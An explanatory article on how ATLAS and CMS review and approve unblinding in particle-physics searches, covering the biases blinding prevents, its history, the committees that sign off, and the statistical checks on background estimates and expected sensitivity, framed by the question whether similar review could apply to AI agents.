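# How ATLAS and CMS approve unblinding, and whether the same review would work for AI agents

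## Blind analysis at the Large Hadron Collider

In a blind analysis, physicists settle their method before they look at the data that decide the result. Looking at those data is called unblinding. The technique is meant to keep physicists from steering a measurement, usually without noticing, towards the answer they expect or hope for. ATLAS and CMS, two large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, use it for many of their searches for new particles. Before unblinding, the analysts must stop work until colleagues have reviewed the method and approved access to the data. A similar review could be required before an AI agent (a language-model system that plans and carries out a task by running code and using tools) sees outcome data. How much of the physicists' review would carry over depends on what it does and, first, on the problem it is meant to solve.

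### Counting events

The LHC drives two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27 km ring and collides them inside detectors. ATLAS and CMS are two of these detectors, and the names also refer to the collaborations that run them, each with more than 3000 physicists (Junk and Lyons, 2021, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). Protons collide at the centre of each detector about a billion times a second. The electronics can store at most about a thousand of these collisions per second, so a set of fast algorithms, called the trigger, selects which ones to keep. An event is one stored collision, with the tracks and energies of the particles that came out of it.

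A search looks for a process that some theory predicts but nobody has seen. Known processes, called the background, can leave the same traces in the detector. To suppress the background, analysts keep only events that meet a series of requirements, or cuts, such as containing two muons that are each above a certain energy. A blind search hides the signal region, which is the selection of events in which the sought process would show up.

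The search then compares the observed number of events with the number expected from background. In the notation of *Open statistical issues in particle physics* (2008), the observed number n follows a Poisson distribution with mean εs + b, where b is the expected background, s measures the strength of the possible signal, and ε converts s into events that the detector would catch. Suppose the background prediction is 20 events and the theory predicts 10 more. If the experiment counts 31, the signal strength relative to the prediction, written μ, is (31 − 20)/10 = 1.1, where 0 means no signal and 1 means exactly the predicted signal. Even without a signal, the count typically varies around 20 by about √20, or 4.5 events, so a count of 24 is unremarkable. For a discovery, particle physicists want an excess that background alone would produce with a probability below 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds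 to five standard deviations.

All of this depends on the background estimate of 20 events being right. Simulation alone is often not accurate enough, so analysts correct it using real data from a control region, a selection with little expected signal. Suppose the simulation predicts 400 background events in the control region and 25 in the signal region, but the control region data contain only 320. Analysts then scale the simulation by 320/400, which reduces the estimate in the signal region from 25 to 20. The same factor may not hold closer to the signal region, so they test it in a validation region, a selection between the other two. They predict the count there by the same method and compare it with real data before anyone looks at the data in the signal region.

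### How watching the data makes a signal

In the same search, the analysts expect 20 background events, and there is in truth no signal. They can see the signal region, which holds 22 events. Four of their cuts have no obviously correct value. Each could be slightly higher or lower, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer either. Each shift moves a thin slice of events, with 2 expected background events, into or out of the selection. Two of the slices are currently inside and happen to hold 0 events and 1 event. The other two are just outside and hold 3 and 4.

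The analysts tighten the first two cuts, which removes 4 expected events but only 1 observed event. They loosen the other two, which adds 4 expected events and 7 observed ones. The prediction is still 20, but the count has risen from 22 to 28. Background alone gives 22 or more events about 36% of the time, but 28 or more only about 5% of the time. Each slice's count was unremarkable for an expectation of 2, and each change was defensible by itself. On average, keeping slices with high counts and dropping those with low counts adds about 2 events to the excess with four slices, and more than 5 with ten.

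Tuning just ten cuts can be enough to create a false signal. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, start from 2500 background events and apply ten cuts that each keep 90%, which should leave about 872. If tuning makes each cut keep 1% more than it should in the signal region, the excess compounds to about 10%, or 91 events. The natural scatter is 30 events, so this would look like a signal of three standard deviations, though they say an average bias of 1% per cut is hard to reach in practice. Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, simulated a more modest case that is probably a better guide to the effect of innocent tuning. It also used about 2500 events and ten cuts, but each threshold could move only between 0.88 and 0.92. Over 1000 artificial datasets containing only background, tuning produced a false signal averaging 1.1 standard deviations and raised the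 chance of a three-sigma result from 0.2% to 4.5%.

In 1984 the Crystal Ball collaboration reported a new particle with nearly nine times the mass of a proton, based on a peak in a photon energy spectrum. Harrison, in *Blind Analysis*, lists the cuts used to obtain the peak, including some rather arbitrary limits on the number of particles in the event and additional "tuning" cuts. The most effective cut was on the angle between the photon and the nearest other particles, and without it the peak disappeared. The collaboration had chosen the cuts while looking at the data. When it later analysed a second batch of data blind, it found no particle.

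Besides moving cuts, analysts can bias a result through their choice of when to stop looking for bugs. They look for a bug when a number is surprising, and may well find one, but stop looking when they get the number they expected. Klein and Roodman suspect that this "stopping bias" is the most common kind in the field. They looked for it in past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. Compared with the averages in print when each measurement was made, the measurements have a χ² (a measure of total disagreement) of 131 for 83 degrees of freedom. Compared with the 2004 averages, they have a χ² of 250 for about 82. Experimenters therefore tended to agree more with their predecessors than with the value the field later settled on. Klein and Roodman note that shared techniques with a shared flaw would produce the same pattern, so this evidence is circumstantial,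 and the Crystal Ball episode is more persuasive.

Blinding is a remedy for this one problem. A badly calibrated detector gives the same wrong answer whether or not anyone was watching.

### From free quarks to BaBar

Blind analysis is older than particle physics. Around 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to build part of the apparatus at an angle near 340° without telling him the exact value. He measured the angle, which gave him his result, only after the analysis was complete.

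Accounts of blind analysis in particle physics usually start with a claim about quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons. Quarks carry a third or two thirds of the electron's charge, and physicists have found them only bound inside other particles. At Stanford, LaRue, Fairbank and Hebard (1977), in *Evidence for the Existence of Fractional Charge on Matter*, levitated small niobium balls in a magnetic field and measured the charge left on them. Two of three balls heat-treated on tungsten had measured charges of +0.337 ± 0.009 and −0.331 ± 0.070 of the elementary charge, close to a third. Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977) reported that the group announced the result in Washington after twelve years of work, and that many physicists withheld judgment. A further paper in 1981 reported 39 measurements, of which 14 matched a fractional charge.

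To calculate a ball's charge from its raw oscillations, the group had to make many decisions, such as which runs to accept and which corrections to apply, and it could see the resulting charge as it made them. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, suggested that the computer add a random number to each charge before showing it, and that the group subtract that number only after making every decision. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, counts this as the first use of blind analysis in particle physics and adds that the group published nothing further on free quarks. According to Oser, the group did apply the method to new data, and after the subtraction the charges showed no clustering at a third. Both accounts can be true if the group never published the blind result, but then the most famous success of blind analysis is hard to check, so it is safer to cite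 the story for the origin of the idea than as proof that it works.

Alvarez's random number is a hidden offset, which leaves the events visible but disguises the result of the fit. The other main technique, the hidden signal region, appeared around 1990 in E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that looked for a forbidden decay of the kaon. E791 hid the candidate events in that region until it had fixed its cuts, so that nobody could count them. A hidden offset suits precise measurements of a single quantity. LHC searches hide a region instead, because their results depend on the number of events, which an offset would leave visible.

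In both of these experiments, the analysts blinded themselves. BaBar, an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center that studied particles called B mesons, also involved other members of the collaboration. Roodman writes in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that the collaboration had reservations at first, but blind analysis became its standard method and often a part of its internal review. Analysts presented their work and made changes while the result was still hidden. They unblinded when a wider analysis group or a review committee was satisfied.

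Harrison describes what a BaBar working group normally heard before it gave permission in a search for a rare decay:

- how the analysts had chosen their cuts and characterised the background
- how many background events they expected in the signal box
- what fraction of true signal events would survive the cuts
- the expected statistical sensitivity
- an estimate of the systematic errors

The review works because the committee can check every item on the list without knowing the result. A committee that already knows the result can be biased by it, just as the analysts can, and will go easier on a method that has produced the expected number. Klein and Roodman recommend this procedure to large collaborations in general, with a wider group, not the analysts alone, approving the decision to unblind. Once permission was given, unblinding a BaBar search was, in Harrison's words, "essentially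 just a counting exercise", though there might be a party around the terminal for high-profile results.

### What ATLAS and CMS blind

The LHC experiments were somewhat hesitant about blind analysis. At a conference in March 2007, before the collider had produced any collisions, de Jong (2007), in *Challenges for Early Discovery in ATLAS and CMS*, expected strong pressure for early results and competition both within and between the two collaborations. He reported that blind analysis had come up as a protection against bias, but had "raised internal discussions (at least in ATLAS) on the feasibility". He gives neither the arguments nor the outcome, but the rest of his talk suggests one difficulty. The detectors were new, and their jet energy scale (the calibration of energy measurements for sprays of particles) would initially be uncertain by 5 to 10%. Physicists who have to learn from the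 data how their detector behaves cannot blind all of the data. Junk and Lyons describe the usual solution in particle physics, which is to leave the control samples open and blind only the signal region. This is open to a separate objection, because it still relies on people not looking at the signal region early.

Some physicists also thought blinding would make them miss discoveries. Klein and Roodman tell of a colleague who was looking for a rare decay of the pion and put all his effort into reducing backgrounds, because an earlier experiment had ruled out anything above one decay in a million. Then he heard that a group at CERN had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. He looked in his own data and found the signal, which had been visible since the first day. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) complains more broadly that blinding may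 have slowed the pace of discovery compared with earlier decades. That comparison is weak evidence, because many other things have changed since then and the easy discoveries were made first. The pion story is harder to dismiss, although opening a small sample of the data would have been enough to catch a signal that large.

CMS blinds its searches for new particles and, more than a decade after the discovery of the Higgs boson, its measurements of that particle's properties. CMS has explained publicly that it blinds the Higgs measurements to avoid tuning an analysis towards deviations from the standard model, the established theory of particles. Usually at least two independent teams carry out the steps of an analysis, and the signal region stays blinded until the wider collaboration has signed off through a series of groups and committees.

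Other analyses are less suited to this method. To measure how often a common process occurs, analysts generally have to study the signal events themselves to learn how efficiently the detector records them, which leaves little to hide. Roodman's second difficult case is the search for a peak that might appear anywhere in a spectrum, where there is no obvious place to put the box. He also thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. Analysts can still blind them if they can estimate the background independently of the range they are searching. Roodman's criteria are for particle physics in general and predate LHC data, and practice at the LHC varies even among searches. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* finds that physicists often treat blinding as official policy but apply it inconsistently.

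The people and checks involved in the review have names of their own:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Analysis note | The long internal document that describes an analysis in full and on which the review rests |
| Convener | A physicist with an appointment to lead a physics group and oversee its analyses |
| Analysis Review Committee (ARC) | The small CMS committee, typically of three people, that reviews one analysis |
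| Editorial board | The small ATLAS committee that reviews one analysis and its paper |
| Closure test | A check that a method returns the right answer on a sample where the answer is known |
| Nuisance parameter | A quantity in the fit that is not the result but is uncertain and affects it, such as a background rate |
| Pull | How far a fit moves a nuisance parameter from its starting value, in units of its uncertainty |
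| Asimov dataset | An artificial dataset equal to the expected values, for running the fit without real signal-region data |
| Partial unblinding | Opening a fraction of the signal-region data as a test before opening all of it |

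## Who must agree before the signal region is opened

To unblind a search at ATLAS or CMS, analysts generally need the agreement of their physics group's conveners and the small committee that reviews their analysis. Both collaborations keep the exact rules on internal pages and hardly mention unblinding in their published outlines of the review, so the best evidence comes from a few searches whose history is public.

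### From proposal to journal at CMS

CMS has published an outline of how it produces a paper, shortened from a February 2011 article. SPRACE's *CMS Physics Analysis*, a guide last revised in 2016 for a CMS group in São Paulo, describes the same committees and much the same documents, so the main structure probably changed little between 2011 and 2016.

| Step | Who decides | On which documents | Minimum notice |
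|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Conveners of the physics group | A presentation | |
| Registration | Follows from the conveners' decision | Entry in the CMS Analysis Database | |
| Working-group talks and pre-approval | Conveners, who call the pre-approval meeting | Analysis note and slides | One week |
| Committee review | ARC | Analysis note and the analysts' answers | |
| Approval of the result | The collaboration, after hearing the ARC's opinion | Frozen documentation and a talk | Two weeks |
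| Collaboration-wide review | Every signatory may comment | Draft of the paper | Deadline set by e-mail |
| Final reading | Publication Committee | Final draft | |
| Journal | Editors, with anonymous referees | Submitted paper | |

The conveners can reject a proposal. If they accept it, any CMS member can look up the topic in the database, see who is working on it and ask to join. The analysts then report regularly to the working group until the conveners are satisfied enough to call the pre-approval meeting. One of the analysts defends the work at that meeting in front of other members, and CMS says the discussion can get very heated.

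The Physics Coordinator, who oversees the whole collaboration's physics programme, and the chair of the Publication Committee jointly appoint the ARC. They often ask senior members to suggest reviewers with the right skills for the analysis. The working group oversees the analysis up to pre-approval. The ARC then takes over and stays with it through the rest of the process, including the final line-by-line reading of the paper.

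CMS has separate approvals for the physics, steered by the Physics Coordinator, and for the paper, steered by the Publication Committee. If CMS approves the physics before the paper is ready, it can release a shorter public document, called a Physics Analysis Summary, in time for a conference.

### The search for three massive bosons

CMS doesn't mention unblinding in that outline, so permission could come before pre-approval, while the conveners are in charge, or after it, when the ARC has taken over. A partial answer comes from the search that became the collaboration's 1000th paper, which the particle physics magazine Symmetry describes in *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper*.

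W and Z bosons are the heavy particles that carry the weak nuclear force. The standard model predicts that proton collisions will occasionally produce three of them at once, but nobody had observed this. A small team from Fermilab and the University of California San Diego proposed to look for three W bosons, and the CMS subgroup for that area of physics agreed. Hannsjörg Weber, a postdoc on the team, called this the easy part. The first full analysis had poor sensitivity, so the team started over and built a new selection tool, which then had to pass CMS's quality control. The team also teamed up with a group at Northwestern University that had the same idea. They still did not observe the process, and in March 2019 they published the search as CMS's 899th paper.

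The team then widened the search to all combinations of W and Z bosons. Two more institutes joined, and two of their graduate students developed a machine-learning method to separate signal from background. After nine months of rework, the team was confident that it could detect the process at the predicted rate. Analysts can estimate sensitivity from simulation and control regions, so they and their reviewers can tell that an analysis is too weak without opening the signal region.

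Next, the conveners and then the ARC questioned the team over several rounds. Weber says colleagues are "extra stringent" with anyone who wants to claim a discovery. The team saw the signal within a few hours of receiving permission to unblind.

The team then had to defend the result to the ARC and, after that, to the whole collaboration. Comments from non-specialist members showed the team that readers could misinterpret the results, so it reworked the paper to prevent this. After another month of intense review and the final reading, the Publication Committee submitted the paper to *Physical Review Letters* in June 2020. According to Weber, the review took four months in all.

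In this search, both the conveners and the ARC had to be satisfied before unblinding. They probably gave permission after pre-approval, because that is when the ARC takes charge, and before the approval talk, at which the collaboration judges the result. It is less certain that permission came after pre-approval, because CMS also writes that the ARC is involved in the last stretch before that step, so the committee could have consented then. One discovery claim is also weak evidence for a general rule, although it is consistent with the series of sign-offs that CMS requires before it unblinds its Higgs measurements.

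### From proposal to journal at ATLAS

ATLAS has similar layers of review. Two conveners lead each physics group for two years at a time, according to CERN's *Experimental HEP Analyses*, a set of teaching slides about ATLAS. The physics coordinators above them also serve for two years and decide whether to approve analyses.

*A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the life of a paper into four phases. In Phase 0, ATLAS registers the analysis, forms the analysis team and identifies the conveners who will oversee it. A group convener also requests an editorial board, and the proposal must be approved. The editorial board enforces ATLAS policies, reviews the analysis and its documentation, and decides whether the work is worth publishing in the proposed form. It can therefore follow an analysis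 from early on, whereas the ARC at CMS joins shortly before pre-approval.

The board's main source is the internal note, the ATLAS version of the analysis note. According to CERN's teaching slides, it should be detailed enough to let someone repeat the analysis, including file names and software versions. Any ATLAS member can read the note, but nobody outside ATLAS can.

The remaining phases deal with the paper. In Phase 1, the draft goes to the whole collaboration, and comments from members and the editorial board are then discussed at a paper approval meeting. In Phase 2, the draft circulates again, and the text is closed to further editing after another meeting. The chair of the Publication Committee signs off on the paper, and the Spokesperson, who heads the collaboration and is responsible for the scientific quality of its results, gives it a final review or delegates the signature.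 ATLAS then submits the paper to a journal, and the editorial board helps the analysts answer the referees.

Araque Espinosa and colleagues omit unblinding from their outline of these phases. The teaching slides say only that analysts receive permission "during approval procedure". To find out who gives it, one has to look at individual searches.

### Sixteen months to permission

Public meeting slides document one ATLAS search over almost nineteen months, from its first editorial board meeting to the presentation of its results for approval. The search was for a heavy new particle, X, that decays into a Higgs boson and another new particle, S. The Higgs boson would show up as two photons with a combined mass of about 125 GeV, so the team hid all events with a combined mass between 120 and 130 GeV. The editorial board's three members came from three different institutes, none of which was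 the Beijing institute that presented the analysis.

The team's first two meetings with the board were on 2 February and 26 September 2022 (Zhang, 2022, *Analysis Overview*), and a third followed on 9 December. The team then worked through a list of requests and reported back in "closure slides", which show that each request has been dealt with and are unrelated to closure tests. The first set, *X → SH → γγ + leptons Unblinding Approval Request Closure* (Zhang, 2023), is dated 30 January 2023 and includes a demand from the board to see the completed statistics appendix before unblinding.

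The review was still open on 29 May, when Zhang (2023) presented a second set of slides with the same title. By then, the team had answered hundreds of comments on the internal note, which had grown to about 250 pages. The remaining requests included a fit that used real data from outside the hidden range. The team had to send its answers to the conveners of two physics groups as well as to the editorial board. If they were satisfied with the slides, no further meeting was necessary.

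| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2022 | First editorial board meeting |
| 26 September 2022 | Second editorial board meeting |
| 9 December 2022 | Third editorial board meeting |
| 30 January 2023 | First closure slides |
| 29 May 2023 | Second closure slides |
| June 2023 | Permission to unblind and first look at the data |
| 25 August 2023 | Results at the physics group's approval meeting |
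| May 2024 | Public paper |

The team received permission to unblind in June. Zhang (2023), in *First Look on X → SH → γγ + leptons Unblinding Results*, reports that approval had come the week before and shows limits from the unblinded data, which were close to what the team had expected if there was no signal. Zhang (2023), in *X → SH → γγ + leptons Unblinding Results*, presented the limits to the physics group for approval on 25 August, after a draft of the paper had been through a round of comments. The paper, *Search for a resonance decaying into a scalar particle and a Higgs* (2024), appeared the following May.

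About sixteen months passed between the team's first meeting with the board and permission to unblind, but only two and a half months between that permission and the group's approval meeting. Some of the sixteen months went to ordinary analysis work, so the figure does not show how long the reviewers took. The timing does mean that the board had most of its influence on the method before anyone knew the result.

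Reviewers can also ask for changes that make a search less sensitive. Sha (2023), in *HH → γγ+ML Unblinding approval request closure*, describes a related ATLAS search for pairs of Higgs bosons. The team circulated its internal note on 9 December 2022, met the editorial board twice and then presented its request to unblind. It received ten requests in response, one of which was to merge some selections that contained too few events for a reliable background estimate. Merging them weakened the expected upper limit on the signal rate by about a fifth, from 14.87 to 17.75. Analysts who want a strong result have little reason to make such a change unprompted. The team received further requests at a meeting on 31 January and was still presenting its answers on 10 March.

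A third search also used the CMS term "pre-approval". Fadol (2022), in *AIs for the HBSM pre-approval*, answers questions from a pre-approval talk two weeks earlier, including six items marked as required for unblinding. Pre-approval in that ATLAS group clearly came before permission to unblind. All three examples are searches involving Higgs bosons or similar particles from 2022 and 2023, and other ATLAS groups may do things differently.

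### Rules that outsiders cannot read

Fadol links to the approval steps for at least one ATLAS physics group, but the page is protected. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much notice an unblinding request needs, whether the physics coordinators must countersign it, or what happens when the conveners are satisfied and the editorial board is not. The same gaps exist for CMS, whose published notice periods apply to the pre-approval meeting and the approval talk but not explicitly to unblinding.

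Even a plan to unblind can be confidential. When a speaker wanted to end a slide by saying that an analysis planned to unblind and publish in the coming months, Pleier, writing for the ATLAS Physics Office, asked for the line to be removed. He gives no reason, but the announcement could start rumours about a result nobody has seen, and it would put reviewers under pressure to keep to the schedule.

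An experiment can publish its rules for unblinding while keeping individual analyses secret. STAR, an experiment at Brookhaven that collides atomic nuclei, published its procedure in *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data collected by the STAR* (2019). Before each step of unblinding, the analysts give their code to a review committee, in addition to the usual checks by their working group. Once the committee is satisfied, the analysts present their work to the group's conveners and the physics analysis coordinator. The decision is based on the working group's review of the documented procedures, the code and the estimated uncertainties. Outsiders can check whether STAR followed its published procedure, which they cannot do for an ATLAS or CMS search.

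### What the reviewers stand to lose

The reviewers come from outside the analysis team so that they are not judging a method they have spent years on. They did not choose the cuts and will not have to redo the work if they send it back. They must still belong to the collaboration, because only members can read the internal note and few outsiders know the detector well enough to notice what the note leaves out. Journal referees don't see the paper until long after unblinding. But colleagues who share the analysts' training and tools may also share their mistakes.

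Members also have a personal reason to review carefully, because they sign the paper. ATLAS puts about 3000 names on each physics paper, including people who never worked on the analysis, because separating everyone's indirect contributions would be too complicated. At CMS, physicists start signing a year after they join and stop a year after they leave. Boaz Klima, chair of the CMS publications committee at the time of the three-boson paper, told Symmetry that a mistake would "jeopardize the reputations of thousands of scientists". Junk and Lyons say that a wrong result would undermine the credibility of everything else the collaboration publishes.

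Shared authorship even affects how reviewers word their questions. CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*, a guide for one group of CMS physicists, tells them to write "Have we considered" a certain uncertainty rather than "Have you considered" it, because the paper is theirs too.

Sharing this incentive among 3000 people weakens it. Each person bears a small part of the damage from a wrong result and can assume that somebody else has read the note. CMS assigns collaboration-wide reviews to particular institutes instead of relying only on goodwill, and the CERN team's turn comes about every four to six weeks. The team's leader then looks for two volunteers to collect comments and present the paper to the others, which the team says has increased participation. But a collaboration-wide review is mainly about the draft of a paper, and in the three-boson search it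 came after unblinding, when everyone could see the result.

Before unblinding, responsibility falls mostly on the conveners and the members of the ARC or editorial board. Such a committee has only about three members, so none of them can easily assume the others will do the work, and colleagues will know whom to ask if a serious error gets through.

Shared authorship could also make reviewers too lenient, because they would share the credit for a discovery. Blinding reduces this temptation because they must decide before anyone knows whether there is a discovery. Blinding helps less in a search such as the one for three bosons, where everyone involved had good reason to expect a signal because the standard model predicted it.

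## What reviewers check before they approve

Reviewers mainly check whether the background prediction is right and whether the fit would measure a signal correctly if there were one. They also check that the analysts have settled the selection and the code. ATLAS writes in *Exploration at the high-energy frontier* (2024), a summary of its searches for exotic particles, that it unblinds a signal region only when the full strategy is in place, including a reliable way to estimate the background and its uncertainties.

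The nearest thing to a public checklist is a set of requests in Fadol's slides. They concern an ATLAS search for heavy new particles that decay into four electrons or muons and something else. Before unblinding, the team had to:

- add plots of the pulls and of the ranking of uncertainties, for the control region and a higher-energy region
- list how many simulated signal events survive each cut, starting from the raw number
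- plan how physicists could later reuse the analysis to test other models
- run signal injection tests
- answer the comments on the internal note
- decide how to treat signals with a very wide mass peak, and say how many of the models this affects

The list is incomplete because it includes only items that were still open after a first presentation. For example, it omits the background estimate, which has to be right before the other items matter much.

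### The control region and the transfer factor

Take a search that expects 20 background events in the signal region and, if the theory is right, 10 signal events. The analysts get the 20 from a control region with 400 data events. In simulation, the signal region contains 0.05 times as many background events as the control region. Physicists call this ratio the transfer factor. Baak, Besjes and colleagues (2014), in *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis*, describe the program that ATLAS uses for most of its searches for supersymmetry, and give the formula as:

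background in signal region = data in control region × (simulated signal region / simulated control region) = 400 × 0.05 = 20

This is the same calculation as scaling the simulation to match the control region data, written in a different order.

The analysts show reviewers the data and the simulation in the control region, and which processes contribute events there. The region should contain mostly one kind of background and almost no signal. If the signal process added 20 events to the control region, the background prediction for the signal region would be 1 event too high and would hide a tenth of the signal.

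The region should also contain enough events. A count of 400 has a statistical uncertainty of 20, or 5%, which adds an uncertainty of 1 event to the prediction. An example in *The CMS statistical analysis and combination tool* (2024), the paper on the CMS fitting program Combine, bases one background estimate on a count of four events. Multiplying that count by a factor of 0.16 gives a prediction of 0.64 events, with an uncertainty of half that amount.

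Many errors cancel in a ratio. If the simulation overestimates both regions by 10%, the transfer factor stays the same. If an error raises the control region by 8% and the signal region by 11%, the factor changes by only about 3%. Baak and colleagues add that analysts often use looser cuts for the control region, to collect more events without making the transfer much less certain. But looser cuts also make analysts rely more on the simulation to connect two different kinds of event.

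An ATLAS search for excited tau leptons, hypothetical heavier versions of a known particle, shows what this can involve. *Exploration at the high-energy frontier* describes the main background as Z bosons that decay into two taus. The signal region requires the pair to have a mass above 110 GeV and the momenta of the two taus to add up to more than 140 GeV. For the control region, the team selected pairs with about the mass of the Z boson and reversed the momentum requirement. The simulation then has to predict correctly how many Z decays have high momentum and high mass, so a reviewer should ask about that prediction. Good agreement in the control region is less informative, because the analysts scale the simulation to match the data there.

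When the simulation is too unreliable even for a ratio, analysts can estimate the background using two cuts that are unrelated for background events. In an example from the Combine paper, 50 events pass only the first cut, 100 pass only the second and 500 fail both. Among events that fail the second cut, one passes the first for every ten that fail it. If the same ratio holds among events that pass the second cut, the signal region, where events pass both cuts, should contain 100/10 = 10 background events. The counts alone give this estimate an uncertainty of 1.8 events. Reviewers need to see evidence that the two cuts are unrelated, because the estimate is wrong if background events that pass one are more likely to pass the other.

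### Closure tests

A closure test on simulated background, where the analysts know how many events are in the signal region, can check this assumption.

A transfer factor derived from a simulation has to be tested on a sample from a different simulation program, because applying it to the same simulation returns the right answer by construction. Suppose the second program's sample has 400 events in the control region and 22 in the signal region, and the method predicts 20 in the signal region, which is 9% too low. The analysts then have to explain the difference or add an uncertainty of about 2 events. If the prediction were 50% too low, they would probably need a different method.

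Two simulations can agree and both be wrong. Junk and Lyons describe the common practice of using the difference between predictions by different teams of theorists as an uncertainty. They report the criticisms that the true value may lie outside the range of the predictions and that the predictions may share errors. The same objections apply to closure tests with two simulation programs, so a reviewer should ask how much physics the programs have in common.

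Analysts run a version of this test when they search for a peak on a smooth background. They fit the background with a smooth curve, and a poorly chosen curve can leave a bump that looks like a signal. To check for this, they fit a signal plus background to a sample that contains only background, so any signal the fit finds is spurious. ATLAS did this when it looked for excited quarks by scanning the combined mass of two jets from 1.1 to 8 TeV, and included the spurious signal in its uncertainties. In a search that expects 10 signal events, a spurious signal of 2 events would be a fifth of the expected signal.

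The choice of curve is partly a matter of judgement. Analysts can try several and see how much the signal changes, but Lyons points out that they ignore curves that fit considerably worse, which amounts to a hard cut. In a newer method he describes, used for the Higgs boson, all the curves contribute according to how well they fit.

### How much a validation region can show

The analysts next test the method in a validation region. In the example, they predict 50 ± 6 events and find 58. Even if the prediction were perfect, the count would scatter by √50, or about 7. Combining this with the prediction's uncertainty of 6 gives an expected scatter in the difference of √(50 + 6²) = 9.3 events. The count is 8 events above the prediction, or 0.9 standard deviations, so the test passes.

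This pass is weak evidence. Suppose the method is flawed and the true background in the validation region averages 60 events, 20% above the prediction. If reviewers object only at two standard deviations, the data would have to exceed the prediction by at least 18.5 events. The difference would average 10 events and have a standard deviation of √(60 + 6²) = 9.8, so it would have to fluctuate upwards by another 8.5 events, or 0.87 standard deviations, before reviewers objected. That happens 19% of the time, so the test would miss a 20% error about four times in five.

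More data in the validation region would help only up to a point. The prediction's uncertainty of ±6 is 12% of its value, so a 20% error is only 1.7 times the uncertainty. Even with unlimited data, the test would catch that error just 37% of the time. The analysts would also have to make the prediction more precise. With 500 predicted events and an uncertainty of 5%, the test would catch a 20% error 83% of the time.

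A missed error does less harm if the analysts also apply the 12% uncertainty to the signal region, because they then allow for an error of 2.4 events there. But a 20% error would be 4 events, which is more than they allowed for.

Baak and colleagues require "satisfactory agreement" in the validation regions before analysts compare the prediction with data in the signal region, but they do not set a threshold. A fixed threshold would be awkward because a search may have many validation regions. *Search for squarks and gluinos in events with isolated leptons* (2015), an ATLAS search for supersymmetric particles, used twelve in a single channel to check the extrapolation in one variable. If twelve such regions were independent and every prediction were correct, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one deviation larger than two standard deviations. A two-standard-deviation threshold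 could also miss a problem, since five independent regions that are each 0.9 standard deviations high would all pass, but together they would be 2 standard deviations high. Reviewers therefore have to consider the regions together as well as individually.

Reviewers should also be careful about what they ask the analysts to do after a mild excess in a validation region. If the team scaled up its background by 58/50 to match that region, the prediction in the signal region would rise from 20 to 23.2 events, which would cancel almost a third of the expected signal. The excess in the validation region could also be signal, because validation regions lie close to the signal region. Placing them further away reduces this risk but makes them a poorer test of the extrapolation.

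### Expected sensitivity

If reviewers accept the background, they need to know what the search could find. In a 2026 tutorial, CMS recommends having the fit inputs ready during the working group's review, because the conveners need to see at least some first results before they let the analysis progress. For a blind search, these have to be expected results.

The analysts can calculate them from an Asimov dataset. With a signal, its count in the example would be exactly 30. The probability of counting n events when the model predicts μs + b is proportional to (μs + b)ⁿ e^−(μs + b), where s is the expected signal and b the expected background. Set n = s + b and divide the probability for μ = 1 by the probability for μ = 0. Twice the logarithm of this ratio is the square of the expected significance:

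Z = √(2[(s + b) ln(1 + s/b) − s])

With s = 10 and b = 20, this is √(2[30 × 0.405 − 10]) = 2.1 standard deviations. The signal would probably show up as a hint, too weak to count as a discovery.

Many physicists use the simpler s/√b, which gives 2.2 here. Lyons warns against it because it ignores the uncertainty in the background and works poorly for very small probabilities. It can also favor absurdly tight cuts. If the cuts leave 0.01 signal events and a millionth of a background event, s/√b is 10, which looks like a certain discovery, but the search would count no events 99% of the time. The longer formula gives 0.4. (Lyons makes this point with 10⁻⁴ background events, but that gives a ratio of 1.)

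Both formulas treat the background as exactly known. A background error of 20% would be 4 events, or 40% of the signal.

| Assumption about the background | Expected significance with a signal |
|---|---|
| Exactly 20 events | 2.1 |
| 20 ± 4 events, with the uncertainty in the fit | 1.5 |
| Really 24 events, but the analysts assume exactly 20 | 2.8 |

In the last row, the mistake makes the search look better and a false signal more likely. With no signal, the search counts 30 or more events about 2% of the time if the background is 20, but about 13% of the time if the background is really 24. The check in the example's validation region would usually miss an error of this size.

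There is no general minimum for the expected significance. A search that could not detect the predicted signal may still rule out larger ones, and Junk and Lyons consider a null result worth publishing if the sensitivity is high. If the sensitivity is too low, the team can rework the selection, as the three-boson team did.

Reviewers should also question sensitivity that seems too good. In the four-lepton search, the reviewers compared the expected limits for two signal definitions and asked whether higher signal efficiency could justify the gain. Fadol replied with a plot of the ratio, which ranged from 1.01 to 3.4 depending on the masses of the new particles.

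The Asimov dataset also helps find bugs. If the analysts build it with a signal strength of 1, the fit must return 1 and leave every nuisance parameter at its starting value. Any other result means there is an error in the model or the software.

### Pulls, constraints and ranking

The nuisance parameters will move when the fit uses real data from the control region. Suppose a calibration has determined the jet energy scale to within 2%. A fitted scale 1% higher than the calibrated value is a pull of 0.5, which is unremarkable, but a scale 5% higher is a pull of 2.5. The calibration may then be wrong, but it is at least as likely that the simulation has some other flaw and the shift in energy scale is compensating for it. In that case, the shift might correct the prediction in the control region but distort it in the signal region.

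The fit can also reduce the uncertainty of a parameter, which physicists call a constraint. This may be legitimate. If the analysts start with an uncertainty of 20% on the total background, the 400 events in the control region will reduce it to about 5%, because they measure the background directly. The same reduction in the uncertainty of the transfer factor would be suspicious, because the count in the control region contains no information about how many events there are elsewhere.

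According to *Review of statistical practices in CMS* (Marini, 2021), CMS studies such constraints to find out whether they are genuine. A simulation with too few events can produce false ones. When analysts simulate the background again with, say, a slightly higher energy scale, random bumps in the new histogram can look like an effect of the change. The real data do not have these bumps, so the fit constrains the energy scale too tightly. Combine can account for the limited size of the simulation with extra nuisance parameters, but reviewers still have to decide whether a strong constraint makes physical sense.

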